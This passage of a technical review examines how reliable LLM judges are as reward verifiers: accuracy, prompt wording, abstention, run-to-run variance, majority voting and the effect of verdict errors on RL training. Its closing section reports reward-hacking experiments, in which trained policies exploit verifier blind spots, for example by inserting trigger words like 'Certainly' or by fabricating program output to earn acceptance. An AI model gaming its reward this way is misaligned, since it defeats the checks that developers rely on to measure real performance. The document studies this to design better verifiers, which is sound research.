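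Much stronger judges can have the same difficulty when the material is long. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 pairs of a model's output and a criterion. Some outputs are research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens. Others are records of coding agents (models that edit software by calling tools step by step), which average about 49,000. Two groups of people independently labelled whether each output met its criterion, agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, and then settled the rest.

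Peng and colleagues scored 18 judges by balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best judge on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best on coding records, at 89.4%. The two groups of annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as a single group of people.

Those scores come from judging one criterion per call. In a smaller experiment with six judges, putting two to four criteria about a research report into one call had effects ranging from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 6.5. On coding records, every judge lost accuracy with four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five, which would put it below the 50% expected from random guessing. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the difficulty of finding evidence for several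 decisions in the same long record.

Putting the whole rubric in one call can still work well when the judge only has to choose among finished responses. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a policy answer the same question up to 40 times, and a judge gave each response one overall score from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring response beat a single attempt by an average of 7.8 points when there were four responses and 17.2 points when there were 40. The judge has to rank the responses correctly, but it doesn't need an accurate verdict on every criterion. However, the judge in this experiment saw the same rubric as the final grader, and such a rubric would not be available for most new questions.

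They also had the judge give feedback, which the policy used to revise its response once. This raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Judging unfinished responses was less reliable. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly chose the most promising of four continuations, Llama-3.1-8B's score on science questions fell from 55.1 to 40.5.

### Strict and flexible instructions

Even with a single criterion, a judge must decide how literally to apply it. Peng and colleagues found two common errors in the judges' explanations. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence. For example, Qwen3.5-27B accepted a table row that had other relevant details but lacked the study title, statistical test and point about industry diversification that the criterion required. In the other, the judge adds a requirement of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a correct description of a software filter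 because the response didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

A strict prompt should reduce errors of the first kind, and a flexible prompt should reduce errors of the second. Peng and colleagues tested both by adding a few sentences to the default prompt, with instructions to require explicit and complete evidence in the strict version and to accept equivalent wording in the flexible one. The table gives the change, in points, in balanced accuracy on coding records, with the judges ordered from strongest to weakest.

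| Judge | Change with strict prompt | Change with flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

An instruction to be strict might help judges that accept too much and harm those that are already strict enough. The two weakest of the six judges gained the most from it, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest, lost 9.2 points. This might be a better explanation than Peng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. On research reports, no change exceeded four points in either direction.

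The smaller changes may mean very little. These tests used a fifth of the benchmark, and only 145 of the benchmark's 843 coding criteria were unmet. If the sample had the same proportion of unmet criteria, it contained about 29, or about seven in each category. Changing the verdict on one of them would then move the overall score by nearly two points.

Majority voting over repeated calls was a safer way to improve the judges, though the gains were modest. Five votes raised accuracy by up to 4.3 points on coding records and by about one point at most on research reports, and further votes added little. With nine votes, GPT-OSS-120B fell 3.6 points below its single-vote score, because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria and voting made those errors more likely.

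The strongest judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also made mostly different mistakes. On average, the errors of any two overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. A prompt that corrects one model's errors may therefore do nothing to correct another's.

### Asking first whether the evidence suffices

A protocol can also allow the judge to withhold its verdict. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, compared four protocols for judging records of AI agents at work:

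- Direct: the judge reads the record and gives a verdict.
- Evidence first: the judge identifies the evidence for its verdict and decides whether it is sufficient.
- Provenance-requesting: the judge may ask to see parts of the record that are missing.
- Second audit: the judge reviews its evidence-first verdict in a separate call, without any new evidence.

Sheshanarayana and Goli ran seven judge models at a temperature of 0 on about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks. Each judge first saw the full record, then a version with some steps hidden, for example by replacing a series of tool calls with a single summary action. They then counted the cases where a judge was right on the full record but gave a wrong verdict, or none, when steps were hidden.

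| Protocol | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Wrong, as a share of verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.8% | 0.7% | 15.9% |
| Evidence first | 10.6% | 24.0% | 13.9% |
| Second audit | 9.4% | 39.9% | 15.6% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the other two. Judges that checked the evidence first gave fewer wrong verdicts, mainly because they gave fewer verdicts overall. The verdicts they did give were hardly more reliable than direct verdicts, so they were not abstaining mainly in the cases they would have got wrong. The comparison is imperfect because each protocol started from a different set of correct verdicts.

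Abstaining may still be the right response when the decisive step is hidden from the judge. In an evaluation, a researcher can send those cases to a person. In training, a program has to turn each of the judge's replies into a reward, and scoring an abstention as 0 would penalize the policy because the judge lacked evidence.

The provenance-requesting judges lost 25.0% of their correct verdicts when steps were hidden, more than the direct judges' 16.4%, even though they could ask for the missing steps. Supplying those steps automatically worked better. Across all protocols and all ways of hiding evidence, it restored 85.5% of the lost verdicts and made only 5.2% of the still-correct ones wrong. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking again with the same incomplete record restored between 22.5% and 33.1% of the lost verdicts, so some of the apparent damage from hiding evidence was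 variation between calls.

When a judge compares a short answer with a reference, usually nothing is hidden from it, so the results on full records are more relevant. On full records, the evidence-first protocol had no consistent advantage over direct judging. On AgentProcessBench, which tests verdicts on single steps of an agent's work, the protocol raised Gemma 4 31B's balanced accuracy from 24.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama 4 Maverick's from 42.2% to 21.8%. On the other three benchmarks, most differences were under three points. These scores count a missing verdict as wrong.

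The evidence-first protocol prescribes steps, but it also changes how much the judge writes and gives it a reason to abstain. None of the studies by Sheshanarayana and Goli, Zhang and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Dash and colleagues compared free reasoning with prescribed steps at equal length, so their results can't separate the value of a procedure from the value of writing more before the verdict.

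An extra step can also make a judge worse. On full records from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.1% with the evidence-first protocol and 56.4% after the second audit. The audit had the same evidence, plus the judge's first answer.

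## How much verdicts change from run to run

In Wang and colleagues' test, the judge gave the same verdict in all five runs on 92.3% of the pairs with SVV and on 78.6% with the bare prompt. The runs differed only in the random choice of words, so they can't show verdict changes caused by rewording the prompt, updating the model or using a different model as the judge.

### Where the variation comes from

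Temperature changes how often a model picks its most likely next token. If a token has probability $p$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $p^{1/T}$. The earlier judge gave TRUE a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the odds of TRUE from 4 to $4^{1/0.7} \approx 7.2$, so the judge replies FALSE in about 12% of runs instead of 20%. At a temperature of 0 it always replies TRUE, although the underlying probability of TRUE is still 0.8.

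This makes the bare prompt's 78.6% less worrying than it looks. A researcher could remove most of the variation by setting the temperature to 0, or could read the probability of TRUE directly, as Su and colleagues did. With SVV, the judge writes several lines before its score, and a different word in any of those lines, such as the one giving the answer type, can change everything after it, including the score.

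Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and that order can depend on how many requests a server handles at once. These differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini's scores varied between runs even at a temperature of 0 with a fixed random seed (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026).

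Changing the prompt, model version or judge affects verdicts differently from repeating the same run. A prompt can give the same verdict in all 50 runs, while a second prompt gives the opposite verdict in all 50 of its own.

### Four measures of the same judge

Suppose a judge accepts response $i$ with probability $p_i$ in each run, and average the following over all responses:

- The majority share, $\max(p_i, 1-p_i)$, is how often a run gives the judge's usual verdict on that response. One minus this is the flip rate.
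- Mean pairwise agreement, $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$, is how often two runs agree.
- Unanimity over $k$ runs, $p_i^k + (1-p_i)^k$, is how often all $k$ agree.

A fourth measure splits the variance of the verdicts into components. One part comes from differences between responses and the other from changes between runs. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share that comes from differences between responses. If $m$ is the average of the $p_i$ over $n$ responses,

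$$\text{ICC} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{m(1-m)}$$

A hypothetical judge grades 100 responses. It always accepts 40 and always rejects another 40. It accepts each of ten others with probability 0.7 and each of the last ten with probability 0.3.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Majority share | 94.0% |
| Mean pairwise agreement | 91.6% |
| Unanimity over three runs | 87.4% |
| Unanimity over five runs | 83.4% |
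| ICC | 0.83 |

The ICC also depends on which responses the judge sees. If the judge always accepted 76 responses and always rejected four, with the other 20 unchanged, the first four figures would stay the same but the ICC would fall to 0.65, because verdicts would differ less between responses while the amount of noise stayed the same. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats values above 0.7 as acceptable for a related measure. By that standard, the same judge would pass on the first set of responses and fail on the second.

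### Two readings of the SVV figures

The share of responses that get the same verdict in all five runs doesn't show how the instability is spread across responses. At one extreme, the judge gives its less common verdict with the same probability $q$ on every response. The bare prompt's 78.6% then implies $q \approx 4.7\%$, from solving $(1-q)^5 + q^5 = 0.786$. For SVV's 92.3%, $q$ is about 1.6%.

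At the other extreme, the judge has a fixed verdict on most pairs and picks at random, with even odds, on the rest. Five random picks all match one time in 16, so if a share $b$ of pairs is decided at random, the share with unanimous verdicts falls by $\tfrac{15}{16}b$. The bare prompt would then have about 62 such pairs out of 273, and SVV about 22.

The two cases predict very different votes on the pairs where the five runs disagreed:

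| | Bare prompt, equally unstable | Bare prompt, coin flips | SVV, equally unstable | SVV, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that split 4–1 | 53 | 19 | 20 | 7 |
| Pairs that split 3–2 | 5 | 39 | 1 | 14 |
| Split pairs that would split again in five new runs | 21% | 94% | 8% | 94% |

The published percentages fit both cases, but the individual votes from the original runs would be enough to tell them apart. Five new runs would provide a second check. A real judge probably falls somewhere in between, with many fixed verdicts and a range of borderline ones.

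If every pair is slightly unstable, any single verdict may be a chance error, but if only a few borderline pairs are unstable, a researcher can find them by repeating the judge call a few times and send them to a person.

### Repeated calls to the same judge

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports data closer to the borderline case. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged which of two responses was better on 29 tasks, 50 times per task at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its majority verdict, which the paper reports as 86% agreement within a judge. That figure measures agreement with the majority verdict, so two single runs would agree less often.

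The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks. The flip rate on one task reached 56%, which is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality, so flips were probably more common than they would have been if the judges had compared a good response with a bad one.

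The 13.6% also reflects more than random sampling. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two responses in each run, so a judge that tended to favour the first response would change its verdict when the order changed. At a temperature of 0, the flip rates over ten runs fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical differences on the provider's servers, but if the order still varied, it could explain some of them.

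The order in which a judge sees two answers can have a large effect on its verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed LLM judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76.2%. A verifier that compares one response with a reference doesn't have to choose between two candidates, so inconsistency rates from preference tests probably overstate how often its verdicts change.

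Averages vary much less than individual verdicts. When Feng and colleagues repeated their whole evaluation ten times with two Qwen3 models, the average inconsistency rate had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 percentage points. On the German benchmark, Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score of a single answer had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 across runs. A researcher who reports a benchmark average can usually ignore this variation, but a training algorithm uses each score separately.

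In the pre-registered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how much of the variation between repeated scores came from temperature. Twelve models scored up to 2,377 student essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7, and some of the essays again at 0. The temperature setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variance, depending on the judge. Lowering the temperature made the judges more repeatable but not noticeably stricter or more lenient, since average scores changed by at most nine points on a scale of 1,000.

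### New prompts, versions and judges

Sunkavalli's main set consisted of 977 Portuguese practice essays, which all 12 judges scored. The variance of the scores came from these sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and essay topics | 60.2% |
| How strict each judge was overall | 16.7% |
| Judges' differing views of particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Repeated calls to the same judge | 7.8% |

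Averaging many calls to one judge can remove only the last 7.8%. The choice of judge accounts for 32.0%, about four times as much. The strictest and most lenient judges' average scores differed by 219 points on the 1,000-point scale, yet all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

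Updating a model can also shift its scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A researcher who switched models halfway through a project could mistake such a shift for a change in the essays. Sunkavalli used all the models through a single platform, so differences in the serving software may explain part of these shifts. The provider also withdrew one of the models during the study, so some of the results cannot be reproduced exactly.

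Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score the same 200 answers for each measure. The standard deviation between judges was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large as the variation within GPT-4o mini's repeated scores. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. It was highest for the factual correctness of answers to questions, compared with 0.55 for that of summaries. The higher agreement on answers to questions is mildly encouraging for checking against a reference, since judges have less to disagree about when an answer is short.

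The judges disagreed partly because they applied rules differently. GPT-4o mini marked a claim as unsupported unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference. A written protocol could specify in advance which standard to use, so some of the variation between judges may be avoidable.

In Yagubyan's study, the two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of 29 tasks, or 76%. This isn't directly comparable with the 86% agreement within a judge, because each majority verdict came from 50 runs, which removes most of the random variation. Single calls to the two judges would probably agree less often. With only 29 tasks, true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 88%.

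Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten of the tasks, with 20 runs per prompt and judge. The majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. Yagubyan calls the prompts semantically equivalent, but the second one added step-by-step instructions, and it generally made the verdicts less consistent. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with SVV. Ten tasks are too few to settle the matter, and the majority can change by chance when verdicts on a task split about evenly, but step-by-step instructions alone don't seem to guarantee stable verdicts.

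Fixing the criteria first may help more. Feng and colleagues found that judges that wrote their own rubric before comparing answers were inconsistent 16.1% less often. The wording of a rubric can matter too. When Sunkavalli paraphrased a rubric, the judges' order from strictest to most lenient stayed almost the same in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

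### Stable scores that disagree with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judges with human raters on 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times with the same rubric.

| Judge | All three scores identical | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
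|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | +9.5 |

LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent but less accurate judge. On mathematics questions, its scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.026).

Qwen2.5-7B's consistency of 92.3% matches SVV's only by coincidence, because the two were measured differently. Qwen2.5-7B's figure covers three runs instead of SVV's five, and the judge had to repeat an exact score out of 100 instead of a verdict. Tiwari's description of the judging doesn't give the temperature either, so a low temperature may partly explain the high consistency.

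The human raters agreed unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967 between their scores. In Sunkavalli's English essay sets, the scores of two trained raters correlated at between 0.62 and 0.77. GPT-2's answers may have been easy to rate because so many were plainly bad, which would make the judges' low correlations an even worse result.

### What a majority vote can repair

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$ on every response, independently in each run. A majority of three is wrong if two or three of the votes are wrong:

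$$E_3 = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

A majority of five is wrong if at least three votes are wrong:

$$E_5 = 10e^3(1-e)^2 + 5e^4(1-e) + e^5$$

| Error of one vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Voting makes verdicts more accurate when the judge is usually right and less accurate when it is usually wrong. The table also assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every response, which Wang and colleagues' results contradict. With the bare prompt, their judge was wrong on 20.9% of the pairs. If those errors had been independent in each run and equally likely on every pair, all five runs would have agreed on only 31% of pairs, but they agreed on 78.6%. The judge must therefore repeat most of its errors from run to run.

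The two readings of the SVV figures put rough numbers on what voting could achieve. If every pair were equally unstable, an unlimited number of votes would lower the bare prompt's error from 20.9% to 17.9% and SVV's from 8.1% to 6.7%. If the unstable pairs were coin flips, voting wouldn't help at all. The best results would come from borderline pairs on which the judge leans towards the correct verdict. If it were right 70% of the time on all the unstable pairs, unlimited votes would lower the bare prompt's error to about 13%. If it were wrong 70% of the time on them, voting would add almost eight points of error instead. (These calculations treat the published accuracy as that of a single run.)

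Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled judges several times at a temperature of 0.7 and estimated $\rho$, the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same item. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judge always repeats its verdict. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, $\rho$ was 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models and 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models.

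Yang and colleagues predicted the effect of voting with a formula that gives each item its own probability of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread depends on $\rho$. Under this formula, a judge that errs 20% of the time with $\rho = 0.7$ would still err 19.5% of the time with three votes and 19.3% with five. Its predictions for LLMBar were typically within 0.8 percentage points of the observed accuracy, compared with 7.8 points for the formula that assumes independent votes.

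The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of the comparisons with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because it was wrong more often than right, independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 44.5% with three votes and 43.1% with five. Its errors were so closely correlated that extra votes had little effect, and the small rise amounts to about eight comparisons.

Yagubyan reports that it takes an average of 11 votes to match a judge's 50-run majority 95% of the time. On the less stable tasks, even 50 votes weren't enough. The remaining mismatches are only departures from the judge's own usual verdict, though the paper describes them as incorrect outcomes. For example, a judge that always accepts B2, the wrong explanation of the bridge closure, would match its 50-run majority every time.

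When a judge's error is a steady bias, comparing its scores with human scores works better. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how strict each judge was, then adjusted that judge's other scores by that amount. This reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements over particular essays, which a single correction can't remove.

Adding different judges to the vote helps only if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues' mixed panels gained less than independent errors would predict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text, with three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were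 independent.

Some of those shared errors may come from the labels. Most of the criteria used a rating scale, and the judges received rewritten rubrics instead of the human raters' original instructions. If the raters followed a convention that the rubrics left out, every judge could miss it. The strongest judges in Peng and colleagues' study, by contrast, mostly made different mistakes from one another, so a mixed panel might help more there.

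Judges that follow the same procedure may also miss the same errors. If every judge on a panel followed the SVV steps exactly, they would all accept A5, the airport response about the wrong year, no matter how large the panel was.

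## How verdict errors enter the training signal

A wrong verdict changes the advantage of every response in its group, but a little algebra shows how much of the correct signal survives.

### What remains after subtracting the group mean

Let $r^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $r$ be the verifier's verdict. Suppose the verifier errs at fixed rates, FPR for false positives and FNR for false negatives. A wrong answer then earns FPR on average, and a correct one earns 1 − FNR. One formula covers both cases:

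$$E[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\,r^* = \text{FPR} + J r^*$$

The factor in brackets is the Youden index, J. If the true rewards in a group average $m^*$, the verdicts average FPR + $Jm^*$. Subtracting this from the expected verdict on response $i$ gives

$$(\text{FPR} + J r_i^*) - (\text{FPR} + J m^*) = J\,(r_i^* - m^*)$$

The false-positive rate cancels because it raises every expected score by the same amount, leaving the true advantage multiplied by J. For example, in a group with two correct answers out of eight, the true advantage is 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each incorrect one. With a J of 0.5, the policy receives 0.375 and −0.125 on average.

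On Wang and colleagues' 273 pairs, J was about 0.37 for rules, 0.57 for the bare prompt and 0.83 for SVV, based on the reconstructed counts. The pairs were deliberately hard, so J on a policy's own outputs could be quite different. For graded scores like SVV's, the same derivation works if J is defined as the average score of correct answers minus the average score of wrong ones.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, $\sigma$. In a theoretical analysis, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups the expected advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$. False positives on a hard question increase $\sigma$, which shrinks the gap further. The table gives the gap for groups of eight as a share of the gap a perfect verifier would produce, calculated from the error rates on the 273 pairs.

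| Verifier | No division | Division, half of answers correct | Division, one in eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 37% | 40% | 37% |
| Bare prompt | 57% | 58% | 47% |
| SVV | 83% | 84% | 75% |

The bare prompt loses much of its lead over rules on the harder question because it accepts so many wrong answers. Wang and colleagues trained without the division, so the first column fits their method best.

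### A group of eight wrong answers

These are averages, and a single group can differ greatly from them. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong. A perfect verifier would reject them all, and the policy would learn nothing from the question. If the verifier accepts one by mistake, the group mean becomes 0.125. The accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.875 and the other seven get −0.125. After division by the standard deviation, these become about 2.65 and −0.38. The policy would receive the same signal if the accepted answer were correct.

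The next table shows how often this kind of mistake would happen at the error rates on the 273 pairs, if errors were independent.

| Verifier | Eight wrong answers, at least one accepted | Eight correct answers, at least one rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 48% | Over 99% |
| Bare prompt | 97% | 47% |
| SVV | About 69% | 20–25% |

(For SVV, 17 false acceptances give 68% and 18 give 70%.)

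A false acceptance makes the policy more likely to repeat a mistake. A false rejection can instead make it miss a chance to learn, as when only one of the eight answers in a group is correct and the verifier rejects them all. The rule-based checker would reject that one correct answer 56% of the time.

Even so, random false acceptances need not teach the policy anything in particular. Each of the eight wrong answers is equally likely to be the one accepted by mistake, so each has an expected advantage of zero, as follows from the formula with J. Over thousands of groups, the effects of the mistaken rewards largely cancel out. They don't cancel if the verifier always accepts wrong answers with a certain feature, such as a confident opening phrase.

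### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad and colleagues ask whether random errors only slow training down or also change where it ends. They treat each question as a choice between correct and wrong ways of answering it, and follow the probability $p$ of a wrong answer. In the simplest version, with one correct and one wrong way and a learning rate $\eta$, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

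If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, however noisy the verifier is. If $J$ is zero, $p$ stays the same on average, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Learning is slow when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, and a policy that never produces a correct answer can't start learning.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps, in groups of eight. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and they flipped some of these verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems on its first attempt. The results are averages over five runs.

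| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change in direction at J = 0 fits the theory well. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly severe, given how little the model gained at 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer responses, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero, so the real J may have been even lower. The experiment can't show that noisy training would eventually catch up, because every run stopped after the same number of steps.

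The two runs at J = 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues say this supports their formulas for the late stage of training, but those formulas predict the opposite, that errors should fade faster in the long run when there are no false negatives. The early stage explains the result better. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, the expected gap between correct and wrong answers in a group of eight is 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives.

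Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the policy then settles at a strictly lower accuracy than it would with a perfect verifier, by an amount that depends on the penalty's strength, $\beta$. In their formula, the log-odds of a correct answer rise above those of the original model by about $J/(\beta\sigma)$. For a model that starts at 20% accuracy with $\beta = 1$, it gives a final accuracy of about 68% with a perfect verifier and 41% with false-positive and false-negative rates of 25%. With $\beta = 0.1$, both final accuracies exceed 99.9%. The effect therefore matters mostly when the penalty is strong, though real training runs also stop long before the policy settles.

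Random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, according to Gupta and Joshi. Some of that loss may come from the training setup, which left out the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring the limit in a short test raised the score under random flips by about six points.

### Errors shared by a whole group

Two verifiers with the same error rates can still affect training differently, depending on which responses share an error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems and flipped test results in several ways. In one version, they flipped every result in a group at once with probability $p$. This reverses the sign of every advantage, so the expected advantage is

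$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

With equal error rates, 1 − 2p is also J. The direction of learning survives as long as $p$ is below one half.

Qwen3 8B scored 0.890 on 90 validation problems after training without flips. With group flips at rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within one point of that. It was two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than most of these differences, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

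Flipping individual results did more harm. The table gives the best validation score with 10% of results flipped.

| What was flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every response in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| A single test of one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

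Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but both models did better when the whole group shared the error. A group of eight wrong answers helps to explain why. If the verifier wrongly accepts all eight, every advantage is still zero. If it flips each verdict independently with a 10% chance, 57% of such groups contain at least one false acceptance. (This simplifies the experiment, in which a program could earn partial credit.)

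Lv and colleagues also flipped rewards for whole questions, and Gupta and Joshi report the results. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. Tolerance to noise therefore seems to depend on the model as well as on J.

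Neither result provides much evidence about judges with a persistent blind spot. Plesner and colleagues drew new random verdict flips each time a problem came up, so no error was consistent enough for the model to learn.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A verdict error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the response contains. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always determine the right answer. They added errors to the program's verdicts and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table shows how often a single attempt was correct on 500 new problems.

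| Error added to a perfect verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

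Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors delay training but have little effect on the final result. This conclusion fits Qwen better than OLMo, which was still 13.5 points behind after training with random false negatives.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A model can't avoid the error if the verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of question.

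Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier rewarded responses containing "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word but still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every reward was 1 and the advantages disappeared, so accuracy stopped improving. When the verifier rewarded "python", the model began to write Python-like code and then make up the program's output, which made its answers worse.

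Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of responses that contain the trigger. It is positive if those responses are better than average and negative if they are worse. Four of their OLMo runs with three-word triggers show that the trigger's frequency before training also matters.

| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
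|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "Reason step by" was part of the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was rarer, and the model stopped using it before it did any harm.

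J measured before training can't predict these outcomes. If a trigger is rare at first, the verifier makes few false-positive errors and J is close to 1, but once every response contains the trigger, the verifier accepts everything and J is zero. A lower initial error rate can also lead to a worse result. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first than when it accepted near misses on both sides, but the models did worse.

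Consistent judges can also make errors easier to learn, because a mistake that a judge makes in every run gives the policy a more reliable reward for triggering it. When "python" triggered acceptance only half of the time, the models didn't exploit it and training was almost normal, probably because only correct answers earned a reward every time. A majority vote could make the reward for an error more reliable if the judge makes that error in most runs.

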